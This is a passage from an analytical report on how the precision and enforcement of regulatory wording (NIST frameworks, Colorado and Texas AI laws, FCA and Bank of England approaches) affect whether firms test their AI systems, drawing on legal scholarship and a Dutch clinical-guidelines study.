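The Cybersecurity Framework shows that even a government finds this kind of counting hard. It began with an executive order in early 2013, according to Insurance Journal's *Most Critical Infrastructure Sectors Haven’t Adopted NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2022), and NIST issued it a year later as a voluntary set of standards and practices. It was meant for organisations that run essential services such as power, water and banking. The US government sorts these into 16 sectors and gives each a lead federal agency, so each sector had officials whose job included knowing what was happening in it.

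The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined several times whether lead agencies know how widely the framework is used. In 2018, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found that none of them had measured how far organisations in their sectors had implemented it. The industry councils for the 16 sectors had no measures either, because they don't generally collect this information from their members. Two years later, GAO found that two of the nine lead agencies had developed a method for determining adoption, two had started developing one, and five had none. By then, 13 of the 16 sectors had taken steps to promote the framework, for example by writing guidance on how to implement it.

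GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that, eight years after the framework's release, agencies had determined the extent of its adoption in three sectors, taken first steps to do so in four, and not started in nine. Industrial Cyber's *GAO report calls for critical infrastructure agencies to assess adoption* identifies the three as water, the defence industry and government facilities. Banking and health care were among the nine.

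The GAO reports show what the government could find out about use of the framework. Sectors without measurements may still have used it, and banks in particular may have used it heavily. When GAO asked what stood in the way, officials cited the framework's voluntary nature, limited skills, other priorities and the difficulty of measuring improvement precisely. The first obstacle arises because the framework isn't binding. The last arises at least partly from its wording, since it is hard to count how many organisations have reached an outcome that each may interpret for itself. A precise but voluntary standard would have solved only part of the problem, because officials would have known what to ask but companies could still have declined to answer.

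The water sector produced the most concrete result. The Environmental Protection Agency offered utilities voluntary technical assessments, and the 146 that accepted increased their use of the framework's recommended controls by about 32%. This figure measures what utilities did, and it exists because someone checked. The framework remained voluntary and its text general, so neither a new obligation nor new wording explains the rise. The assessments probably helped, though these utilities had chosen to be assessed and were presumably readier than most to improve. There was also no comparison group, so some of them might have added the controls anyway.

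Government facilities are the exception to the Cybersecurity Framework's voluntary status. An executive order in May 2017 required federal agencies to use the framework, though its text did not change. GAO credits agencies' use of it with better performance metrics and more standardised information. But according to FedScoop's *Agencies need to better track adoption of cyber framework in critical infrastructure*, officials said that each agency could determine its own method of adoption, so two agencies could comply with the order but use the framework in quite different ways.

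### Laws that reward using the framework

States have tried giving legal protection to firms that use the framework, a milder approach than compulsion. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the best-known attempt. It required reasonable care from businesses that used AI in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or insure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a business could demonstrate that care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework.

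That protection was repealed before any business could use it. After a delay, the act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the governor signed its repeal on 14 May, after votes that LawFuel reports as 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

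Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Colorado removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences from its AI law. The law firm welcomes the change as a move from vague standards to "bright-line rules". The new rules are clearer, but they concern notices to consumers, human review of decisions and record-keeping. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group that opposed the change, objects that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. Both descriptions are accurate, since the same bill made the law more precise and removed the provisions that encouraged testing.

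Texas, like Colorado, has passed such a law. Its defence, enacted in 2025, covers firms that discover their own violations through testing, whether or not they use NIST's guidance. It also covers firms that discover violations through an internal review, if they substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile.

The Colorado repeal also removed a chance to find out what counts as using the framework. A business that relied on the protection would have had to show its risk programme to the attorney general or a court, which would have decided whether a spreadsheet of policies was enough to be "consistent" with MEASURE 2.11 or whether the business also had to have tested for bias. Shook, Hardy & Bacon expects that many businesses had already set up procedures for the June deadline and must now decide whether to keep them. A 2027 survey asking those businesses when they last ran a test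 would reveal more about voluntary adoption than another count of who has been influenced by NIST.

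## The reasons firms give in consultations and interviews

Firms seldom tell regulators why they skipped a test, but in 2025 they told British regulators why testing AI is hard. That April, the FCA proposed AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI systems in real markets with the regulator's help, and invited comments. Its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses. Respondents noted a lack of guidance on how to apply and measure principles such as fairness, robustness, safety and security. This is the most direct support from industry for the idea that vague guidance holds testing back.

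Firms asked some specific questions, such as whether 90% accuracy is enough or they need 95%, and whether a model is ready to launch once it does as well as a person or must do much better. Suppose a bank's tool for spotting customers in financial difficulty is right about 90 customers in 100, and the bank's staff are right about 88. The Consumer Duty's requirement for good outcomes doesn't settle whether the bank can start using the tool.

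Almost all respondents also said that AI systems can respond differently to identical inputs, and that deciding how much testing and monitoring to do was a key challenge. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in 50. A tester who asks it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no mistake (0.98^10). Reducing that chance to 5% requires asking about 150 times. A tester told to test "appropriately" could justify asking either ten or 150 times.

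### Who was complaining

The FCA regulates only 15 of the 67 respondents. The other 52 included consultancies, startups, universities, trade associations and large technology companies. One of them, Advai, is the FCA's technical partner on Live Testing. It sells automated testing of AI systems, so it would benefit if the regulator specified which tests firms need. The FCA mostly attributes points to "some" or "many" respondents without separating banks from their suppliers, so the complaint about missing guidance may have come largely from organisations that would not have to follow it.

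Many respondents wanted the FCA to support industry standards. Most of them suggested processes, such as working groups and training forums, and did not specify what the standards should cover or where guidance would help. If unclear guidance were what stops firms testing, more of them would probably have named the rules they found unclear, although the FCA had asked about a testing scheme and not about gaps in its rulebook. A few respondents did name a phrase, the "reasonable steps" that senior managers must take under the accountability regime. They argued that managers who don't know what counts as reasonable hold back from using AI for fear of personal repercussions.

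### Live Testing as an answer

Live Testing addresses unclear expectations through discussion with firms, without changing the rules. The scheme is voluntary and firms compete for places, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA second cohort of AI live testing applications now open* (2026). Applicants need a working prototype that is close to launch. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divides the work into three phases: discovery, framework validation, and testing and evaluation of the system. Throughout, FCA staff and Advai give each firm tailored support on matters such as evaluating the system and monitoring it once it is live.

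The first seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined in October 2025. Some of the systems in the scheme help customers resolve debts or give them financial advice. A bank with a tool for spotting customers in difficulty could therefore discuss the 90% question with the people who would later judge its answer.

Very few firms get that conversation, though. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms but planned only two groups of roughly five to ten each. Everyone else has to wait for the evaluation report, which the FCA (2026) expects to publish in the first quarter of 2027. Respondents repeatedly asked for anonymised case studies from the scheme, and one said that "firms are often more convinced by peer examples than theoretical advice".

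Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep Live Testing separate from its supervision of firms. A small number asked for a safe harbour that would give firms some regulatory comfort if they shared their findings, including failures. These requests suggest that some firms may avoid testing for a reason nobody stated outright. A firm that tests its lending model and finds a bias has a dated record of a problem it now has to fix, which it would not have if it had never looked. More exact guidance would not remove that worry, and could increase it by making a failed test easier to recognise.

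### What banks told the Bank of England

The Bank of England held three roundtables on AI in late 2025: one for challenger banks and larger banks focused on Britain, one for the biggest international banks, and one for insurers. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants supported the principle-based approach of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) because it left them room to innovate. Several praised the PRA's 2023 statement on managing model risk as pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules or guidance on AI.

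Participants also complained that risk and compliance staff, who review the work of the teams building AI, are cautious in ways that may delay launches. They disagreed about whether this caution was excessive. Possible causes were a shortage of people who understand the technology and a wish to be able to show supervisors comprehensive proof of compliance. The second cause suggests that a general principle can lead a nervous firm to check more than it needs to, the opposite of what the vague-wording explanation predicts.

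Several participants also said that traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and AI agents spread. It relies heavily on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which a reviewer can do for a credit formula with twelve variables but not for a large language model. These participants wanted risk managers to focus more on testing and monitoring what the whole system does. About half of the firms in the 2026 survey lack this kind of ongoing monitoring.

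The setting probably made the discussion more polite. The Bank hosted the meetings, officials from the FCA and the Treasury observed, and the subject was what holds firms back from adopting AI. The Chatham House Rule stopped participants from revealing who said what, but the supervisors were in the room, and a bank's head of risk is unlikely to tell them that their principles are so loose that the bank has stopped monitoring its models.

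The PRA's own review of how firms govern AI models was less flattering. It presented the findings to 21 firms in October 2025, at two sessions for chief risk officers. According to the slides in the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), firms often said they decided how frequently to monitor a model based on its tier, a grade that reflects the model's importance and complexity. But their policies generally set no numerical expectations or limits. The PRA judged that monitoring was not frequent enough and warned that checks every six months may be too rare for a model that keeps recalibrating itself.

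Banks seem to have carried the regulator's vague wording into their own policies. A bank could have written "monthly" in its policy, and large banks employ people who could work out a sensible interval. The PRA didn't specify an interval either, even in these slides, where it advises firms to consider whether their current frequency is still appropriate.

In the same review, the PRA found that some firms' lists of models did not match their policies. It gave the example of a policy that rates every AI model as at least medium in complexity and a list that rates AI models as low. Firms can therefore fail to follow even exact rules that they wrote themselves. Some of these mismatches may be clerical errors, but a wrong rating matters when it determines how often anyone checks the model.

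Heads of model risk were franker among themselves. Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together participants from ten banks and building societies that same month. Its summary describes "structural gaps" in model monitoring, validation and inventories that early experiments with AI had exposed. As a consultancy, Oliver Wyman has an interest in finding gaps that consultants can fill. Still, gaps in the inventory are a reason for missing tests, because a bank won't test a model it doesn't know it has, however clearly the regulator describes the test. The other discussions mostly pass over this reason.

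### Wanting discretion and an answer

The respondents who wanted more guidance and the bankers who were content with principles were mostly different people. Most of the first group were not FCA-regulated, while the roundtables consisted entirely of PRA-supervised firms, many with whole departments for model risk. The two groups were also discussing different rules. The PRA is mainly concerned with whether a bank is sound, and bankers have long experience of validating models for that purpose. The FCA deals with the fair treatment of customers, for which the measures are less settled.

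But a single firm can also hold both views. Some respondents suggested that the FCA publish anonymised ranges of performance for similar uses of AI. Suppose it reported that tools for spotting customers in difficulty usually identify between 85% and 92% of them. A bank whose tool identifies 90% would know that its performance was typical, which would give it the protection of a precise standard. Banks would not be obliged to meet the range, so one with unusual customers could still argue for a different measure.

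TheCityUK, the trade body for British financial services, asked for much the same thing. Its *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* calls for work to identify where guidance would be most useful, and to shape it so that it preserves the flexibility of the current regime. Firms have obvious reasons to like this arrangement, but the benefit to customers is less clear, since a firm could cite the published range when it does well and its special circumstances when it does badly.

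### Parliament asks for practical guidance

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA issue comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The committee also accused the authorities of taking a risky "wait and see" approach. According to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026), the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected that description and replied that existing rules already apply to AI.

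Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises the replies, which the committee published on 16 April. The Treasury said that firms must already manage technology risks, including those from AI. The FCA pointed to its testing services and to a 2024 document explaining how its framework covers AI. These answers establish that firms have a duty, but the committee had asked for help with working out what that duty involves.

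In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, defended the Bank's approach partly by writing that industry had specifically welcomed the PRA's flexible regulation. Breeden gave the three roundtables as the source. This is weak evidence that the approach works, since firms might welcome a regime for being well designed or for requiring little of them. The letter's better evidence of pressure on firms to test is that the PRA had made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for 2026, so supervisors would be asking banks about it.

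Breeden also described the feedback on a joint discussion paper that the Bank and the FCA issued in 2022. Many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely, but respondents also suggested that live guidance or best practice could help. Firms were therefore asking for both discretion and reassurance more than two years before the roundtables.

The FCA chose to publish examples of good and poor practice, which appeared in October 2026. A month later, David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings shine "little light on regulatory expectations" (Rundle, 2026). Lawyers earn fees by explaining what regulators expect, so they may notice uncertainty more readily than others. But examples do leave some expectations unclear. If the FCA praises an insurer for checking its claims model every week, other insurers learn that weekly checks are good, but not whether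 monthly checks would get them into trouble.

### Which reasons better wording would remove

Of the reasons firms give, more precise wording would do most to address the lack of an agreed measure, at least where a usable measure exists. For example, a regulator could tell lenders to compare a credit model's predictions with actual defaults every month, and a lender could no longer say it was unsure what to do. Chatbots are a harder case because precise wording can't make up for the lack of a usable measure. A small number of respondents wanted Live Testing to develop ways of measuring the fairness and accuracy of language models' answers, which suggests that they did not think adequate ones existed. Some also said that precise metrics are difficult to set because realistic conditions are so hard to simulate.

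However it is worded, guidance addressed to firms that buy AI does little to change what suppliers do. Respondents said that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose a model's known biases or margins of error. They also said that some large models change continuously without users seeing the changes, so a firm could test a model in March and be using a different one in April. Several roundtable participants suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for suppliers, and exact wording could help in those standards. The 2026 survey found that over half of high-materiality systems came from third parties, so firms can't generally be relying only on internal models, although some respondents told the FCA that limited transparency pushes them to do so.

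The wording of guidance or rules can do little about cost and skills. Respondents mentioned the computing cost of running tests, the difficulty of making them repeatable, and old IT systems that don't connect easily to new models. If a rule named a specific test, firms wouldn't have to pay to design their own, but they would still have to pay for every run and find someone who could interpret the results. A small firm might also have to pay for a test that its simple system didn't need.

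Some respondents said it is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring a model after launch. A regulator could largely solve this with a one-sentence rule requiring each system to have a named owner, and no new science is needed. But a firm's board could already impose the same rule itself. A lack of guidance is therefore not a very convincing explanation for why firms have not named owners, even though guidance might fix the problem.

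Launch pressure comes up only indirectly, when firms describe checks as delays. Several roundtable participants complained that data protection impact assessments, which the law requires in certain situations, slowed their AI projects. The complaint implies that firms carry out these assessments despite the pressure to launch. The requirement is binding, and the data protection regulator has published guidance on when it applies, so this example doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the obligation and how much from clarity. Still, a manager in a hurry seems unlikely to stop for a voluntary test just because it is described more exactly.

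None of these firms said they skip tests because doing so has no consequences, but that isn't evidence either way, because no sensible firm would say it to its regulator. Respondents did say they feared the consequences of launching AI. However, the 2026 survey found monitoring missing from systems that firms were already using. Fear of the regulator might stop a manager from launching a chatbot, but it can't explain why another firm launched one and then didn't monitor it. Law360 reported lawyers' warnings of tougher enforcement, which imply that enforcement had been fairly light until October 2026. More exact wording would not by itself create a penalty, but it could make one easier to impose by giving the regulator something definite to cite.

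## Theories of how precise a requirement should be

Somebody has to work out what an adequate AI test looks like. A regulator can do it once and write the answer into a rule, or state a principle and leave each firm to do it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to write. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to interpret the words before they act, and a court or regulator has to interpret them again afterwards. (A "standard" in this literature is a principle, such as "drive carefully", and not a technical document of the kind NIST publishes.)

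Specifying a requirement in advance saves money when enough firms have to meet it. Suppose a regulator would have to spend £2 million to devise a good leakage test for customer-service chatbots, while each firm could devise a passable one for £10,000. If 500 firms run such chatbots, they would spend £5 million in total, so a rule is cheaper. If only 50 firms do, they would spend £500,000, and the regulator should probably let them devise their own tests.

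Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can find out cheaply, before acting, what it requires. Much of what a principle requires is decided only when somebody judges a particular case. A bank might learn in 2028 that its testing in 2026 was not "appropriate", which would improve its next test but would not help customers whose data leaked in the meantime.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A regulator can fix a simple rule in advance ("test every quarter") or a complicated one, with intervals that depend on the number of customers and the type of data. The common complaint that rules are crude is therefore often about simple rules. A more complicated rule might address it, though it would have drawbacks.

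### Three ways to retire a pilot

The legal scholar Colin Diver illustrates the trade-off with an example in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). Suppose an aviation regulator wants pilots to retire when the risk of letting them fly outweighs the cost of replacing them. It could bar anyone over 60, or anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". It could also publish tables that combine age, blood pressure, eyesight, flying hours and many other measurements, and bar anyone whose combination is listed.

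Diver judges each wording on whether people agree about what it means (transparency), how easily they can apply it to a real case (accessibility), and whether the results match what the regulator wanted (congruence). The age limit is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds some excellent pilots and lets some dangerous 55-year-olds keep flying. "Unreasonable risk" sounds closest to the regulator's aim, but people will disagree about who poses one. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but someone has to take all the measurements and look them up.

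A requirement to test for data leakage involves the same trade-offs. The rule "Make 500 attempts to extract private data every quarter" is clear, but it is wasteful for a tool that never handles private data and may be too little for one that reads medical records. A regulator could vary the number of attempts by type of data, number of users and type of model, but a small firm might then need a consultant to work out which number applied to it.

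Diver does not expect compliance to keep rising as rules become more exact. Clear wording helps at first because people know what applies to them and have less room to argue. Eventually, the effort of finding and applying the right provision starts to reduce compliance. Regulators also have to weigh the costs of writing and applying the rule, and the harm done when it covers cases it shouldn't or misses cases it should cover.

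For AI, these considerations support different kinds of wording. Diver expects the case for transparent wording to be strong where people can easily conceal a harmful violation, as with unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. A skipped AI test is also easy to conceal, since the system looks the same from outside whether or not it was tested. But Diver expects flexible or intricate wording where misclassification has serious consequences, as it could if a test passed a dangerous system.

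Some rules are vague for a less principled reason. Diver points out that rulemaking bodies with many members tend to favour open-ended wording, because the members then have to agree on less.

### One firm's decision

Whether exact wording leads a firm to test also depends on what happens if it doesn't. A simple model from the economics of deterrence puts the pieces together. A firm tests if

C < p × q × F + B

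where C is the cost of the test and p is the chance that somebody examines whether the firm ran it. If the firm didn't, q is the chance that the examiner judges the omission a breach, and F is the penalty. B is the test's private benefit to the firm, such as catching an embarrassing fault before customers do.

The wording of a requirement affects q. An examiner can easily show that a firm broke a rule requiring 500 attempts every quarter. If the rule is to "test as appropriate", the firm can argue that a quick look was appropriate for its system and might win.

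An illustrative firm faces a test that costs £60,000 and brings a private benefit of £20,000. The penalty is £500,000, and the chance of examination is 10%. Under a precise rule, with q at 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.9 × £500,000 + £20,000 = £65,000, so the firm tests. Under a vague but otherwise identical rule, with q at 0.3, it is £35,000, so the firm doesn't test.

But the regulator could get the same result by examining more firms. The table varies only the chance of examination.

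| Chance of examination | Precise rule (q = 0.9) | Vague rule (q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £20,000, no test | £20,000, no test |
| 5% | £42,500, no test | £27,500, no test |
| 10% | £65,000, tests | £35,000, no test |
| 30% | £155,000, tests | £65,000, tests |
| 50% | £245,000, tests | £95,000, tests |

The firm starts testing when the chance of examination reaches about 9% under the precise rule and about 27% under the vague one. Because q is a third as large under the vague rule, the regulator needs three times as many examinations to get the firm to test. Precise wording changes this firm's behaviour only between those two thresholds, because the firm tests under neither rule below 9% and under both above 27%.

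Without a penalty, q has no effect. If NIST made its fairness outcome as exact as New York's formula but kept it voluntary, the right-hand side would still be £20,000, and the firm would still not run a £60,000 test.

The effect of wording also depends on the cost of a test, which varies between firms. At a 10% chance of examination, wording changes this firm's decision only for tests that cost between £35,000 and £65,000. Under either rule, it would run cheaper tests and skip more expensive ones. Less laborious checks had higher uptake in the British survey, which fits this pattern, although differences in clarity or obligation could also explain it.

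The private benefit can even be negative, as it might be for a lender that doesn't want a bias in its model on record. If B is minus £20,000, the precise rule gives only £25,000 at a 10% chance of examination, and the lender doesn't test.

### The cost of finding a method

Exact wording can also help when there is no penalty, by saving firms the work of designing a test. For example, a firm might stand to gain £20,000 from a test that costs £15,000. If the guidance contains the method, the firm runs the test and comes out £5,000 ahead. If the firm has to spend another £10,000 finding a method, the total cost rises to £25,000 and it doesn't run the test.

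This is the best theoretical argument that vague wording alone can stop firms from testing. It applies even when guidance is voluntary and nobody checks compliance, as with most guidance on AI. It also fits respondents' complaint in the FCA's consultation that they lacked guidance on how to measure fairness and robustness.

It has two limits, though. The firm must already want the result, since describing the method won't persuade it to spend £60,000 for a benefit of £20,000. The method also doesn't have to be in the rule. A regulator could keep the principle vague and publish a free toolkit beside it, and this firm would still save its £10,000.

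The model leaves out a lot. Managers rarely know p or q, and some validation teams run tests because they consider it their job, regardless of the calculation. The model is still useful for showing that "make the guidance more precise" can mean making omissions easier to punish or making tests easier to run, so a regulator might do one when the other is needed.

### Requiring firms to plan

A regulator that doesn't know which test to name can require the firm to work it out. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish this approach from rules that prescribe a technology or a result. Under American food safety rules, for example, a fish processor has to identify the points where its product could become contaminated, set a limit for each, decide how often to check it, and keep records. The government requires a plan with these elements, but the firm chooses the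 limits.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries in which firms differ greatly and the government can't easily measure the harm. AI seems to meet both conditions. A bank's chatbot and a hospital's model for spotting patients at risk need different tests, and a regulator can't see most of these systems' mistakes from outside the firm. NIST recommends much the same kind of planning in its framework, but firms don't have to do it.

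Coglianese and Lazer have their own model of why firms don't plan voluntarily. Suppose planning costs $150,000 and has a 10% chance of uncovering a change that would save the firm $1 million, but otherwise finds nothing worthwhile. Planning is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm won't do it. But if the law makes every firm plan, one in ten will find a change that it wants to make without being required to.

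Massachusetts law takes this approach to toxic chemicals. Firms that use large quantities must draw up plans for using less, but don't have to carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The facilities were describing their own conduct, and "some" might mean one small project, but the figure supports the idea that firms often act once they have paid to find out what to do.

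Forcing firms to carry out whatever changes they find can backfire if planning is optional. Coglianese and Lazer add a 10% chance that planning uncovers a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator then makes the firm carry out at a cost of $2 million. Planning then loses the firm $100,000 on average, so a sensible firm doesn't plan. The lender that would rather not know about its model's bias is in the same position. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that when private and public interests diverge like this, the government has to make firms both plan and carry out the changes they find.

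Enforcement takes inspectors who can recognise a bad plan. The US Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply. Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but those inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans.

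In the firm's decision to test, p therefore depends on more than the number of visits. An inspector who reads a bank's testing plan and can't tell whether the tests would catch anything hasn't really examined it. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that when a rule calls for "appropriate" procedures, neither firm nor inspector may know what that means, which leaves enforcement arbitrary. They suggest a middle level of detail, and mention that some agencies pair a general binding rule with specific, nonbinding guidance.

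### When vague rules make firms do too much

Vague wording can increase testing as well as reduce it. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that uncertainty about where the legal line falls can lead people to over-comply, meaning that they take more care than the law requires, to be on the safe side.

In an illustrative case, a firm chooses how many days to spend on testing. Each day costs £2,000, and testing brings the firm no private benefit. The chance of examination is 10% and the penalty for failing is £500,000, so a firm certain to fail if examined expects to lose £50,000. If a precise rule requires ten days, the firm tests for exactly ten days and pays £20,000.

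If the rule requires only "adequate" testing, the result depends on how much examiners agree on what counts as adequate. The table gives the chance of failing an examination, followed by the firm's total expected cost.

| Days of testing | Examiners mostly agree | Examiners disagree widely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, £50,000 | 60%, £30,000 |
| 10 | 50%, £45,000 | 50%, £45,000 |
| 15 | 10%, £35,000 | 45%, £52,500 |
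| 20 | 0%, £40,000 | 40%, £60,000 |

When examiners mostly agree, the cheapest choice is 15 days of testing, five more than the precise rule required, because a few extra days give the firm much more protection. When they disagree widely, extra days add very little protection, and the cheapest choice is no testing. Craswell and Calfee likewise found that modest uncertainty tends to cause over-compliance and great uncertainty tends to cause under-compliance.

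Differences in how well firms can predict a supervisor's reaction could explain why some participants in the Bank of England's roundtables complained of overcautious risk staff while other firms weren't monitoring their AI at all. Large banks probably have a fair idea of what their supervisors expect, while a payments startup with its first chatbot may have none. That is only a guess, since nobody asked either group how predictable it found its supervisor.

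*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes something similar in financial regulation. Principles are supposed to let firms find their own ways to comply, but firms unsure of what the regulator will accept may copy one another or treat all guidance as detailed rules. When Britain's financial regulator told firms to treat customers fairly, consultants sold them broadly similar systems for proving that they did, and Black mentions anecdotal reports of an "arms race" to buy the latest one. There was no detailed research at the time on what firms had done.

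Black also disputes the assumption that a rule's predictability depends on how precisely it is worded. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, set no minimum proportion of shares that joining companies had to offer to the public, but the exchange expected at least 10%, and the advisers who worked in that market knew it. A very detailed rulebook can contain so many gaps and contradictions that nobody is sure how it applies. In the firm's sum, a vague rule could therefore have a q of 0.9 if everyone understands it the same way.

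That shared understanding takes time and a lot of conversation to build, and heavy punishment may destroy it. Black argues that principles need some enforcement to be credible. But if the regulator punishes every wrong guess, firms will demand exact rules to protect themselves, and the principle will turn into a rulebook. Raising p from 10% to 50% under a vague rule might therefore lead firms to spend the next few years lobbying for a checklist, an effect the table leaves out.

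### When precise rules miss the point

Firms can also obey an exact rule while defeating its purpose, which Black and other legal scholars call creative compliance. Black's example is a rule requiring brokers to execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. A broker who wants more time can combine several small orders into a large one so that the rule no longer applies.

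Firms could game an AI testing rule in the same way. If the rule requires 500 attempts to extract private data, a firm could use the same 500 prompts every quarter, after its supplier has adjusted the chatbot to refuse them. The firm would pass every time, even though other prompts could still extract private data. In the model, C is then the cost of the cheapest exercise that satisfies the rule, which may be much lower than the cost of a useful test. More firms would test, but each test might reveal less about the chatbot's faults.

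Exact rules also miss dangers that rulemakers didn't foresee. Five traders at Citigroup's London office developed a program that placed sell orders for government bonds across several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The strategy broke no specific rule because no rulemaker had imagined it. But the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, also had general principles on diligence and risk management, and in 2005 it used them to fine Citigroup £4 million and make it hand over £9.96 million in profits.

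New kinds of AI failure seem likely to cause this problem often. A rule written for systems that only answer questions might not cover agents that send emails and make purchases, while the principle "test for serious risks" would cover both. But the principle helps only if somebody enforces it. In the Citigroup case, the regulator used a vague rule after the damage was visible to everyone, which is easier than penalising a firm for skipping a test when nothing has gone wrong yet.

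Some of Black's evidence also counts against principles. An inspector who says that fire doors must be a certain size has an easier conversation than one who says that the factory lacks "a safe system of work". Similarly, a firm's compliance officer can use an exact rule to refuse a manager who is in a hurry. Under principles, compliance staff must exercise more judgement and defend it, and many may lack the standing to do so. Black cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 30% of financial institutions said their boards did not fully accept or understand the role of compliance, and that this was a significant obstacle.

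Black therefore favours a combination, in which detailed rules support a principle in particular areas and the principle covers the gaps between them. Schuett and colleagues similarly allow for some exact rules within their mainly principle-based approach to frontier AI. For example, a regulator could require a firm to make 500 attempts to extract data from an AI system and also to investigate any other serious risk of leakage. A firm that made the 500 attempts by reusing old prompts could then still be in breach. *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) describes how the financial crisis later damaged the reputation of principle-based regulation, but detailed rules did little better.

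### Predictions that evidence could test

If nobody can penalise a firm for skipping a test, exact instructions should help only firms that want the result but don't know how to run the test. They should help more with unfamiliar tests and at firms without specialists, and not at all when a test costs more than it is worth to the firm. A vague principle accompanied by a free, fully worked-out method should do about as well as an exact instruction.

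Where there is a penalty, exact wording should matter most when checking is moderate. Firms should do little extra testing under a precise law that is almost never enforced, but a lot under a vague principle if competent examiners check on them often. It would count against the model if a precise but unenforced law led nearly every firm to run an expensive test that brought it no benefit, or if closely supervised firms ignored a principle as often as unsupervised ones did.

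Craswell and Calfee's argument implies that, under the same principle, firms that can roughly predict what an examiner wants would tend to test more than necessary, while firms that have no idea would tend to test too little. An average across both groups could hide these errors completely, so researchers would need to ask firms what they think the examiner expects as well as how much they test.

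Creative compliance should be visible in the details of the tests. Under an exact rule, firms should cluster at or just above the minimum, with exactly 500 attempts or an audit on the last permitted day, and failures should mostly come from things the rule didn't tell them to test. Counting completed tests would miss this, because a firm that reuses its old prompts and one that writes new ones every quarter would both count as compliant.

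When a regulator with enforcement powers publishes more detailed guidance, as the FCA has done, any rise in testing could come from clearer instructions or from fear of inspection. Researchers could separate these effects by studying organisations that read the same guidance but are outside the regulator's authority. If those organisations also start testing more, fear of that regulator can't be the whole explanation.

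## Experiments and field studies on vague and specific instructions

Doctors often don't follow clinical guidelines, which professional bodies publish to recommend how to diagnose and treat particular conditions. Some of the wording is as vague as "test as appropriate". Critics cited in *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, a review of how to write them, complain of "weasel words" like "if clinically appropriate", which leave doctors unsure when the advice applies.

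Medical guidelines are useful for studying the effect of wording because the same body often gives the same doctors both vague and clear recommendations. Neither kind is more binding than the other, which avoids one of the main problems with comparing NIST's framework and New York's law.

### What Dutch doctors followed

*Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) reports a study of 61 family doctors in the Netherlands. For three months, the doctors filled in a form after every consultation to which one of ten national guidelines applied. The researchers took 47 recommendations from those guidelines, on subjects such as sore throats and high blood pressure, and rated each one on attributes such as whether it was vague, controversial or based on research. They compared 12,880 decisions with the recommendations.

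Doctors followed the recommendations in 61% of decisions overall, but the figure varied a lot with the type of recommendation.

| Attribute of the recommendation | Followed when it had the attribute | Followed when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
| Vague | 36% | 67% |
| Requires a change in routine | 44% | 67% |
| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

In a regression analysis, which estimates the contributions of several factors at once, the attributes that mattered most were controversy, vagueness and changes in routine. Their effects were mainly independent, so controversy doesn't fully explain why doctors neglected vague recommendations.

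Grol and colleagues say that their results don't allow conclusions about cause, so the 31-point gap between clear and vague recommendations doesn't show how much AI regulators would gain from clearer wording. Guideline writers may use vague wording where the right treatment is uncertain, and doctors may hesitate for the same reason. AI regulators have the same problem when no good test exists.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 12,880 decisions involved only 47 recommendations. Vague recommendations accounted for 18% of the decisions, so there were about eight of them if the decisions were spread evenly. Two or three that doctors disliked for reasons other than vagueness could produce much of the gap.

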